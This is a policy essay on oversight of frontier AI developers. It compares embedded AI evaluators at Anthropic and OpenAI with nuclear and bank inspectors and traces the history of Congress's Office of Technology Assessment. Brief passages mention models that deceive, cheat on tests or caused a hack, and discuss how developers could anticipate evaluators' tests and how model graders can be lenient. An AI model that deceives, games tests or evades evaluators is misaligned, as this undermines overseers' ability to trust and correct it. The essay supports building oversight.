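An inspector based at a developer's site can look at its logs directly, while experts on call still have to ask for them and wait. The US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at power plants since 1978, and bank supervisors do the same at the largest banks. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, but no law required this, and the companies chose the evaluators.

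### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. An inspector typically starts the day in the control room, where she reads the overnight logs, checks the instruments and asks the operators about anything unusual. She sits in on the managers' morning meeting and reads the new entries in the plant's database of faults. Then she chooses an activity to watch, such as a test of an emergency generator. She must make some of her visits at night or on weekends. Specialists from the regional office cover subjects such as radiation protection.

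Federal rules give her "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The company must give her free office space, and its staff may not warn one another that she is coming.

An inspector takes one to two years to qualify, through courses, practice on control room simulators and supervised inspections, with an oral examination at the end. She can stay at one plant for no more than seven years, and her managers visit to check that she is still objective.

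The NRC's published inspection findings don't show which violations its inspectors missed. In a 1989 study, the economist Jonathan Feinstein estimated the missed violations statistically and concluded that some inspectors detected far more than others.

In March 2002, a hole was discovered in the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel, leaving only about a centimetre of lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's on-site inspectors had received a plant report from 2000 with a photograph of rust-coloured deposits on the lid, but did not recognise what it meant. Later reviews attributed this partly to a lack of training on this kind of corrosion. NRC headquarters had also drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but then let it run until February 2002.

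Security guards were sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC received a complaint about this in March 2007 and passed it to the plant's owner, which said it could not confirm the claim. A guard's secret video confirmed it that September.

At Davis-Besse, the inspectors had the evidence but lacked the knowledge to interpret it. At Peach Bottom, the guards behaved differently when nobody was watching. Neither case suggests that the inspectors had become too sympathetic to the companies they inspected.

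### Examiners at the largest banks

There is better evidence from banking that inspectors grow too close to the companies they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had not acted sooner. He found that they deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. One person told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

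Large numbers of examiners did not help much either. About 100 federal examiners were working at JPMorgan in 2012, when traders in its London investment office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left figures for that office out of its routine reports to one of its regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which was slow to ask for the missing figures.

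Bank supervisors rotate examiners to try to keep them from getting too close to the banks they examine. At the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the examiner in charge of a large bank normally moves on after about five years. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether this makes examiners stricter, but a 2014 study by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues comes close. State and federal examiners alternate on a fixed schedule at many state-chartered American banks, so the researchers could compare how each rated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. Banks failed more often where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones.

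The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking, which fits the mixed results of the revolving-door studies. The examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources.

Distance can also weaken oversight. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela found that after regulators closed local field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. An overseer therefore does best to keep people close to the company and have someone from elsewhere repeat their work on a fixed schedule.

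### The company-paid laboratory that criticised its owner

In 2010 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England, to look for security flaws in the equipment it sold to British phone companies. The centre's staff had British security clearances, but Huawei employed them.

The British Parliament's intelligence committee objected to this in 2013. The government kept the laboratory, gave GCHQ the lead in choosing its senior staff, and in 2014 set up an oversight board. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board. Its other members came from government, the phone companies and Huawei. Each year an accounting firm checked whether the laboratory was free from interference by Huawei's headquarters.

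For its first few years the board reported that the arrangement was keeping the risks under control, but in July 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance of this. The laboratory's engineers read source code, the version of a program that people write, while phone networks run the machine code that a company builds from it. To show that the two match, an engineer builds the program herself and compares the result with what is running. Huawei's build process was so complicated and inconsistent that the engineers could not do this reliably, and they might have spent months studying a program that differed slightly from the one in the network. The board also found that Huawei had poor control over software it took from other suppliers.

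The March 2019 report was harsher. In one product for mobile phone masts, the engineers found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program. Whenever someone discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have had to find and repair every affected copy. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion on better engineering, but the board had seen nothing to make it confident that this would work, and it again gave only limited assurance. British officials blamed the flaws on bad engineering and did not think they were deliberate.

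Engineers paid by Huawei supplied the evidence for two damaging public reports about the company. I would not expect the same from every company-funded laboratory, because theirs reported to a board whose leaders could understand its findings and did not need Huawei's goodwill.

An AI evaluator has a similar matching problem, because she may test one version of a model while customers get another, or the same version with different filters. A digital fingerprint of the weights can show that they haven't changed, but it doesn't cover the filters, the instructions or the monitoring software.

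### Evaluators inside AI companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He cited bank supervisors as a precedent and committed Anthropic to the plan that September.

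In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei asks for legislation that would require all frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators, and would require government agencies or testers they license to test frontier models (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Auditors would also stage mock cyberattacks to see whether a thief could steal a model's weights (Deutscher 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*).

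Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when the company may already have been using it internally for months. Apollo says tests at that stage could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument holds for any embedded evaluator.

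Six staff from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, work as evaluators at Anthropic, where they have desks and company computers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive details. Readers may therefore get a conclusion without all the evidence for it.

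Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. METR already had deep access earlier in 2026, when it tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The new terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), give narrower access than an employee has. METR may set its own priorities, but its first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind so far. Apollo gets a team of six for four months.

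OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is a useful safeguard. The rule still weakens one of the main advantages of working on site, which is hearing in casual conversation about problems nobody has written down.

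Another of the four, Goodfire, studies what happens inside a model as it works. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### Would these evaluators be a real check?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

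Social ties are hard to avoid in such a small field, and METR deserves credit for disclosing them. But Anthropic can end METR's access and is not obliged to act on what METR finds, whereas a nuclear plant's owner cannot remove an NRC inspector and a bank cannot remove its examiners. The comparison with bank supervisors therefore fits Amodei's proposed law much better than what Anthropic has done so far.

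An embedded evaluator can also check the wrong thing. When OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that a model that refuses a dangerous task could have done it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, considers this defensible but points out that OpenAI chose to risk overstating the model's capabilities rather than understating them. An evaluator who checks only that OpenAI followed its own method would never question that choice. Martino Lena wants the EU AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, and to have developers explain them.

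### Hungary's plan for a European team

In October 2026 Hungary circulated a discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of public experts from the EU who would work inside the companies. According to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, they would join during development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a model. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, said on 1 December that developers' voluntary promises were not enough.

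The team would have more authority than METR, but the EU would have to find people to staff it. METR has put six evaluators in Anthropic. Doing the same at five companies would take 30 experts, about three-quarters as many as work in the AI Office's whole safety unit. A rotation limit would increase the number needed, since each team would need trained replacements.

### Buying tests from outside

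The AI Office already buys expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with modelling risks and building evaluations. The work was split into six lots, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The average lot, €1.5 million, would pay for roughly five specialists for one year at the cost IFP assumed for American staff. This is a cheap way to get a biologist who knows how to test models, but it won't pay for much continuous monitoring.

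CAISSI worked with Scale AI on the DualChem chemistry test under a joint research agreement. American law lets an agency contribute staff and facilities to such an agreement, but no money. Scale could build good tests, and the government knew more about the risks and chose chemistry as the subject. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the decisions itself, but that Scale could build similar tests for any other subject.

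Scale has an interest in becoming the government's regular supplier, and Meta bought 49 percent of the company in June 2025, in non-voting shares. Neither fact makes DualChem a bad test, but CAISI would need its own staff who could tell whether a set of questions happened to suit Meta's models.

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), a draft bill by representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the US testing centre license and supervise independent verification organisations. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

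Licensing testers creates more work for the public body than it may seem to, because the body has to decide which testers are competent and notice when one becomes careless. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a proposed testing requirement would bind developers only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with new models. It adds that, because there are only about five frontier companies, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

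### Who pays and who chooses

| Arrangement | Who employs the inspectors | Who chooses them | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | NRC | NRC | Mostly plant owners, through fees |
| OCC bank examiners | OCC | OCC | Banks, through fees |
| Huawei centre | Huawei | Huawei, with GCHQ leading on senior posts | Huawei |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Anthropic | Mostly METR's donors |
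| AI Office contractors | The contractor | European Commission | EU budget |

Industry fees fund some of the most independent inspectors in the table. Nuclear plants and banks must pay these fees regardless of what the inspectors find, and they cannot choose other inspectors. METR depends less on developers' money, although it has received free computing power from them, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. But it works at Anthropic only because Anthropic invited it. Testers without such relationships often cannot get full access, according to the same article.

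The best evidence comes from pollution audits. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors routinely reported figures just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. Auditors were assigned to these plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. Later the auditors also earned bonuses for accuracy. The new rules made auditors 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

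The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. Bodies that oversee AI could adopt all of them, with a levy on developers to fill the fund. Random assignment would be the hardest to adopt, because there are few good testers and many have ties to at least one developer.

Repeating some of the tests is easier, if the public body has engineers who can do it. Suppose a licensed tester runs 50 tests on a model and gets five wrong. If CAISSI picks ten of the 50 at random and repeats them properly, it has about a 69 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. A body that had contracted out all its technical work could not repeat those ten tests itself.

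### When the overseer's tools come from the company

Overseers increasingly need AI to do this work. If an evaluation produces 10,000 transcripts and each takes a person ten minutes to read, reading them all takes about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. An AI model can read them in an afternoon and flag those where the tested model seems to have cheated. Models can also invent new test situations, play the user and grade the answers.

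The best tools for testing models often come from the companies under review. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, free software in which one model questions another and a third grades the conversation. UK AISI used an early version to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri's code is public, so the institute could check how it worked, but nobody can check a model running inside such a tool in the same way.

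A model may be too lenient when grading related models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in 2024 that language models tended to rate their own writing above text by other models or people, even when human readers saw no difference in quality. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. Two models from one company may also share a blind spot, so that the grader misses the fault the evaluator is looking for.

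If an evaluator sends her questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer may also be able to read them, learn what the overseer is looking for, and prepare for the next test. It could also cut off access to the model during a dispute, and an office that had stopped training people to read transcripts would struggle to continue its work.

An overseer can avoid some of this by running an open-weight model on its own machines. The model may be several months behind the frontier, but it is often good enough to sort transcripts, and its maker cannot see the questions or switch it off. The evaluator could run it on the same transcripts as the developer's model and personally review every case where their results differ. Planted faults would test these models as well as they test human evaluators.

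## Why was the US Office of Technology Assessment abolished, and what replaced it?

Lawmakers decide what powers and money an oversight body gets, so they need some technical understanding too. From 1974 to 1995, the US Congress had its own agency to help them with this, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It produced about 750 studies and other papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress stopped funding it, although the congressman who defended the cut on the House floor praised its "invaluable service".

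### Advice from outside the executive branch

In the 1960s and early 1970s, Congress had to vote on expensive and complicated projects, such as a supersonic airliner and missile defence. Much of its technical advice came from the executive branch, often from the people seeking the funding. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) argues that Congress created OTA mainly to get independent advice. Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat behind the idea, also wanted early warning of the harm new technology might do, especially to the environment.

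Opponents feared that OTA would become a covert regulator and called the idea "technology harassment". Others asked why existing agencies could not do the work, an objection raised again in 1995. President Nixon signed the law in October 1972, and OTA opened in early 1974 with Daddario as its director.

### How OTA made a study

Twelve members of Congress governed OTA, with three Republicans and three Democrats from each chamber. The chairmanship alternated between the House and the Senate every two years. This board appointed the director and approved every major study. It could also consult an outside council of ten experts and the heads of two other agencies that serve Congress: GAO, which audits government programmes, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions.

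A full study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began with a request from a committee's chairman, supported by the committee's senior member from the other party. If the board approved, OTA assembled a panel of 12 to 20 outsiders who were likely to disagree. For a 1993 study of drug prices, it brought together economists, activists and drug company officials, both liberal and conservative. The panel suggested approaches and criticised drafts, but its members did not have to agree. OTA's staff remained responsible for the conclusions, according to *The OTA Legacy*, an archive the agency compiled as it closed.

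Up to 100 other outsiders might then review the draft. Before OTA published it, the board checked that the staff had considered all the relevant interests. The whole process took one to two years and cost about $500,000.

The finished report set out several policy options, with the arguments for and against each, and recommended none of them. This frustrated some members, and one leading congressman complained that he needed "clear strategic advice". But Republicans and Democrats could both use it without accepting somebody else's political choice.

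### What happened to the polygraph study

In 1983 a House committee asked OTA whether polygraphs worked. The Reagan administration wanted to use them more widely on federal employees. OTA's staff collected and compared the existing research. They ran no experiments, and the law barred OTA from operating laboratories.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that polygraphs detected lies in criminal investigations better than chance, but with considerable error rates, and it found no scientific support for using them to screen employees. Screening is harder because few of the people tested are guilty. Suppose five of 1,000 employees are spies and the test is right 85 percent of the time. It will flag about four of the spies and 149 innocent people, so fewer than 3 percent of those it flags will be spies.

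In 1988 Congress strictly limited employers' use of polygraphs. Keiper (2005), in *Science and Congress*, gives OTA's findings much of the credit. But Congress exempted the government, so intelligence agencies could keep using polygraphs to screen staff.

A 1994 study of the Social Security Administration's plan to spend more than $1 billion on new computers had a more measurable effect. OTA considered the upgrade sound but found that the agency had not thought enough about how it would use the new machines. Keiper writes that Congress saved several hundred million dollars by working from OTA's options, which is more than OTA cost in a decade. Many other reports had no such visible result.

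### How big was OTA?

Accounts of the closure usually put OTA's last annual budget at $21.9 million and its full-time staff at 143. The Congressional Research Service puts the budget at $21.3 million, probably because it subtracts about $0.7 million that Congress took back during the year.

Other sources put OTA's staff at about 200. Congress had capped the permanent staff at 143, so the office also hired people temporarily for particular studies. About 40 percent of its researchers had temporary appointments, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. These temporary staff largely explain the higher figure, though some official counts may also include contractors.

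### Senator Kennedy's aides

OTA nearly failed in its first years. *O.T.A. Caught in Partisan Crossfire* (Norman, 1977) reported that most of the senators on its board had some of their own aides working in the office. When Daddario announced his resignation in May 1977, a *New York Times* columnist claimed that Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's Democratic chairman, had forced him out to make room for an aide. Daddario had long planned to leave and later denied that Kennedy had pushed him out.

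The episode still damaged OTA. Marjorie Holt, the board's Republican vice-chair, resigned within a week, complaining that Kennedy and his allies dominated the board. In one of their quarrels, Kennedy wanted OTA to make a quick study of the evidence behind a proposed saccharin ban, and Holt believed he was only looking for support for his own position. That summer, Congress gave OTA just over $7 million, about $1.6 million less than requested.

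The next director, Russell Peterson, was a chemist and a former Republican governor of Delaware. He stopped board members from placing their aides at OTA. When a senator threatened to halve the budget in response, Peterson replied that he would rather have half the money and a credible organisation.

Peterson had less success in setting OTA's agenda. He consulted more than 5,000 outsiders and drew up a list of long-term subjects, which included population growth and contraception. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican on the board, objected strongly, and Peterson left in early 1979 after little more than a year.

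His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, kept the independent staff but let the committees choose most of the subjects. This worked well politically. By 1991 members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, according to a study quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019). But Daddario had also wanted OTA to warn Congress about problems that no powerful member had asked about, and Gibbons's approach made that less likely.

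### The missile-defence paper

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles. OTA hired Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, to examine whether lasers and similar weapons in space could provide such a shield. In April 1984 he concluded that the chances of this were too remote for the public or policymakers to count on.

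Carter's study was a "background paper", so it needed neither an advisory panel nor the board's approval. *Reassessing the Office of Technology* (Warner, 1984), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, gives the most detailed account of the dispute. Carter's study cost $29,700, and the director could spend up to $30,000 without asking the board. Board members received it on a Monday, a senator released it on Tuesday, and on Wednesday Gibbons read long passages of it to a Senate committee.

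In June the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, saying it contained numerous errors. Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's objections to three outside experts and followed their advice not to withdraw it. Warner objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. He also accused OTA of revealing sensitive information. An Army official had warned Carter that the draft contained such information, and OTA had published the paper without a formal security review.

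Carter seems to have been right about the technology. The government ended Reagan's programme in 1993 without putting any such weapon in space, and OTA's more thorough reports in 1985 and 1988 were also pessimistic. But OTA had skipped the panel of opponents on one of the most divisive subjects in American politics, and its own advisory council told Gibbons not to let it happen again. He had not fully solved the problem by that autumn, when Warner counted about four critics of missile defence for every sympathiser on the panel for the next study.

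Warner wanted the board to control OTA more tightly but did not want to abolish it, and he thought its quality control was as careful as that of similar agencies. Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican on the board, was more worried. A month before the paper came out, he warned that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking on such partisan subjects.

### The votes of 1995

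In the November 1994 elections, Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in four decades. They had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and Senate Republicans soon proposed closing OTA. The House never appointed its six members of OTA's board for the new Congress, so half the seats were empty and OTA had fewer defenders when it faced closure.

The House Appropriations Committee removed OTA's funding from the 1996 budget for Congress. The committee wrote that CRS or GAO could take over any OTA work that was still necessary. Amo Houghton, a Republican who had served on OTA's board, proposed a compromise that would have moved OTA into CRS, with 50 fewer jobs and $15 million a year instead of $22 million.

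The Congressional Research Service writes that the House did not pass Houghton's amendment, but it also quotes the Senate Appropriations Committee, which wrote soon after the House acted that the amendment had been adopted. The Senate committee is the more reliable source because it was responding to the bill the House had sent it.

The committee rejected the transfer. During the Senate debate, Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, argued that no other agency could do OTA's work, but the agency's supporters lost. Congress provided $3.6 million for 1996 to pay for an orderly closure, and OTA shut on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so OTA still legally exists but has no money, board or staff.

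### Was it about saving money?

OTA cost about 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself. Houghton's compromise would have saved a third of that cost and kept most of the staff. Keiper argues that closing the whole agency also let Republicans prove they were serious about cutting their own budget. This explains why they wanted to close an agency in 1995, but not why they chose OTA.

### Did other agencies do the same work?

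Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's budget, said that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the General Accounting Office (GAO) "can do the same thing as OTA". The Senate Appropriations Committee disagreed, even though it also wanted to close OTA. It considered OTA and CRS so different that merging them would "substantially harm" CRS.

Later events suggest that the Senate committee was right. Congress told GAO to try a technology assessment, and GAO published its first in 2002. Congress probably would not have needed to build a replacement for OTA if one had already existed.

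### Was OTA too slow?

The complaint that OTA was too slow was fairer. It typically took 18 to 24 months to finish a report, and House members serve two-year terms. A new member who wanted to know about a technology in her first month might not get the answer until after the next election. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee, said OTA had no feel for the "legislative rhythm".

Slowness probably lost OTA some support, but it doesn't seem to have been the decisive reason for its abolition. OTA's staff also gave briefings, testified and wrote shorter papers while a study was under way. Many of the subjects they studied could wait. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, members of Congress sought out OTA's 1993 reports on weapons of mass destruction. When OTA closed, Congress at first turned more often to the National Academies, whose studies regularly take even longer.

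### Did Republicans think it was biased?

According to Keiper, many leading Republicans thought OTA was too liberal, though few said so publicly. Some still resented the missile-defence reports, and a few remembered Kennedy's aides. A group of conservatives had already tried to end OTA's funding in 1993.

The way OTA chose its subjects also hurt its standing, because even a fair study could look partisan if Democrats had picked the subject. Democrats controlled the House for all but OTA's last nine months, so Democratic chairmen requested nearly all of the House's studies.

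But Republicans controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1987, when the dispute over missile defence was at its worst, and OTA's budget kept growing. According to Warner, the budget rose from about $12.1 million in 1982 to $15.6 million in 1985. OTA's reports on deregulation also annoyed Democrats, and Houghton, who tried hardest to save it in the House, was a Republican. So suspicion of bias was probably not enough to close OTA, though it left many Republicans with little reason to defend it.

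### Did too few members use it?

Only committee chairmen and the board normally requested full studies. Any member could ask for something smaller, such as a briefing or a workshop, but most had little to do with OTA. In January 1995 the Democratic chairmen who had used OTA most lost their positions, and the many new members had hardly heard of it.

CRS and GAO survived the same budget cuts. CRS answers questions from every member's office, so abolishing it would have made work harder for every member who voted on the cuts. This comparison is the best evidence that OTA closed because too few members needed it, although CRS and GAO were also much older and larger, which may also explain why they survived.

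OTA was closed when it was because of the drive to cut Congress's budget, and it was the easiest agency to close because it had few users.

### Neutral and easy to ignore

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), Bimber argues that OTA did best by staying neutral because it had to serve two parties and dozens of committees, whereas a president can choose advisers who share his aims. He also found that OTA had a less formal role in making policy than the other agencies serving Congress.

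Cato Unbound argues that neutrality left OTA with few enemies but nobody who would fight for it, and suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's support. That seems doubtful, because an agency that depends on one party is in danger whenever the other wins, and in 1995 OTA would have needed Republican support.

In 2003, the science-policy scholars David Cash, William Clark and colleagues argued that expert advice influences decisions only when it is salient, credible and legitimate. Salient advice answers a question somebody currently has to decide, credible advice is technically sound, and legitimate advice comes from a process people consider fair. They also found that efforts to improve one of these qualities usually weaken the others.

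The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) applies this to OTA and concludes that the office earned credibility and legitimacy "but never salience". "Never" is too strong, since the polygraph and Social Security studies clearly answered questions that committees cared about. But OTA had little salience for the hundreds of members who never asked it for anything.

Inviting opponents onto an OTA panel made a study more legitimate but delayed it by months. Carter's paper was highly salient because it appeared the day before a Senate hearing on its subject, but it was also the one that critics found easiest to call unfair.

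### GAO builds a science team

Congress gave GAO up to $500,000 for a trial assessment in 2001. GAO chose to study fingerprint scans and other biometric technology for border control, consulted 35 outside experts, and published the result in November 2002. By April 2020 it had published only 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year, whereas OTA had completed 15 to 20 full studies a year in the early 1980s.

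In January 2019 GAO created a larger team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. It started with 49 staff, planned to grow to between 100 and 140, and has since passed 100. That is closer to OTA's size, but the staff also audit federal science programmes and write guides to estimating the cost of large projects, so they spend only some of their time on technology assessment.

Being part of GAO protects the team, because Congress would find it much harder to abolish its main auditor than a small office most members have never used. But in 2020 the Congressional Research Service noted that no law gave GAO the task of technology assessment, which Congress had assigned only through the committee reports that accompany budget bills. Critics also doubted that an organisation of auditors could discuss values and distant possibilities as OTA had. Auditors usually check whether a programme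 did what it was supposed to do, but lawmakers considering a new technology often don't know yet what they want a programme to do.

### Who will read the advice?

In 2018 Congress commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration to study whether it needed a new science office. The academy's report, published in October 2019, found that Congress had become less able to use expert advice. Committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, while members' own staff spent more and more time answering messages from voters.

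The academy recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and appointing a congressional science adviser, who would watch for new developments and help committees hire technical staff. Takano (2024), a California Democrat who has long campaigned to bring OTA back, told a House subcommittee that Congress had strengthened the two agencies but had not created the adviser position.

The academy did not evaluate whether to revive OTA, because Congress had made clear that it wanted GAO to do this work. Michael McCord, a member of the report's panel, told Congress that reviving OTA wouldn't be a terrible idea. But Congress had chosen not to for almost 25 years, and he doubted that it would keep supporting a new office.

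The main attempts since 2004 support his claim. The Congressional Research Service describes the budget proposals. Office of Sen. Tillis (2019) and LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022) cover the two earlier bills.

| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $30 million for a technology assessment centre at GAO | The House rejected it |
| 2019 | $6 million to restart OTA | The House approved it, but the final budget left it out |
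| 2019 | Bipartisan bill for a faster and more accessible office | Did not become law |
| 2022 | Similar bill, H.R. 6573 | Died in committee |
| 2026 | New bill, H.R. 10946 | Introduced on 29 October |

### Two European offices

Several European parliaments set up offices that resembled OTA. The Danish Board of Technology became famous for its consensus conferences, at which a group of ordinary citizens questions experts for several days and then writes its own conclusions. Some American reformers wanted a new OTA to use similar methods. But in 2011 the Danish government decided to stop funding the board, which has operated since 2012 as a private foundation without its official role.

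Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology opened in 1989, at first with donated money. Parliament later took over the funding and made the office permanent in 2001. It is best known for its short briefings. Doctoral students on placements write many of them, and outside experts review them. Like OTA's reports, the briefings don't recommend a policy, but a member of Parliament can read one in one sitting, and the office writes for all members, not just those who chair committees.

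The contrast between the two offices fits the explanation that OTA had too few users, but two cases can't prove that short briefings keep an office open. Britain's office is also cheap and has never angered a government as much as OTA angered Reagan's, and either difference could also explain why it survived.

### The bill of October 2026

The latest bill would reopen OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Takano introduced it with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. Sean Casten, one of the sponsors, says he can judge energy technology himself but cannot claim the same expertise in cybersecurity or genetic engineering (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026).

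According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the proposed office would have to answer questions within two weeks. It could employ scientists and engineers for up to a year while they are on leave from universities, companies or research groups. It would also coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating their work.

The two-week limit addresses OTA's lack of salience. If a member wanted to know whether a bill should give government testers access to the weights of frontier models, a specialist could explain within two weeks what testers can learn from the weights and how a company might protect them from theft. But she could not bring developers, security experts and civil liberties groups together in that time to argue about the consequences. The office would also produce longer studies for such questions, according to the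 Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*.

One-year postings would keep the staff's knowledge current, which matters particularly for AI, but they suit quick answers better than long studies. An expert who started a study at OTA's usual pace would leave at least six months before it was finished. Experts on leave from AI companies would also have the same conflicts of interest as other temporary recruits from industry.

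The bill specifies no funding. The most recent request was for $6 million a year, less than a fifth of OTA's last budget after adjusting for inflation. At the cost per post that the Institute for Progress assumed for CAISSI, $6 million would pay for 17 people. If each of the 535 members of Congress asked one question a year, each employee would have to answer about 31, or roughly one every seven working days, and would have no time left for the longer studies.

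Congress also has little time to pass the bill, which will lapse in early January 2027 when the current Congress ends. The sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

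## Why has the US AI testing centre had skilled staff but little influence?

Unlike the Office of Technology Assessment, which still exists in law but has no money, the US government's AI testing centre gets money from Congress every year. But no law sets out its duties or obliges anyone to listen to it. Officials have therefore been able to rename it twice, replace a director within days and stop it from publishing some of its findings, all without a vote in Congress.

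### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under an executive order President Biden had signed the month before. It put the institute inside NIST, its measurement and standards agency. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but Commerce kept the institute going.

In June 2025 the centre became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that governments had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The centre's present name, CAISSI, reflects Trump's order that the executive branch call AI "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's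 *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

The centre's work changed less than its name. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre was expected to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek.

One of the centre's current duties is in tension with its testing work. According to NIST, it must represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The body that tests American models for the government is therefore also supposed to defend their makers against foreign regulators.

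### What $10 million a year buys

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about half a percent of the $1.85 billion that its parent agency, NIST, received, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which advocacy groups, universities and companies asked Congress for more funding.

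Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million. That figure includes half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, which the centre is spending over two years.

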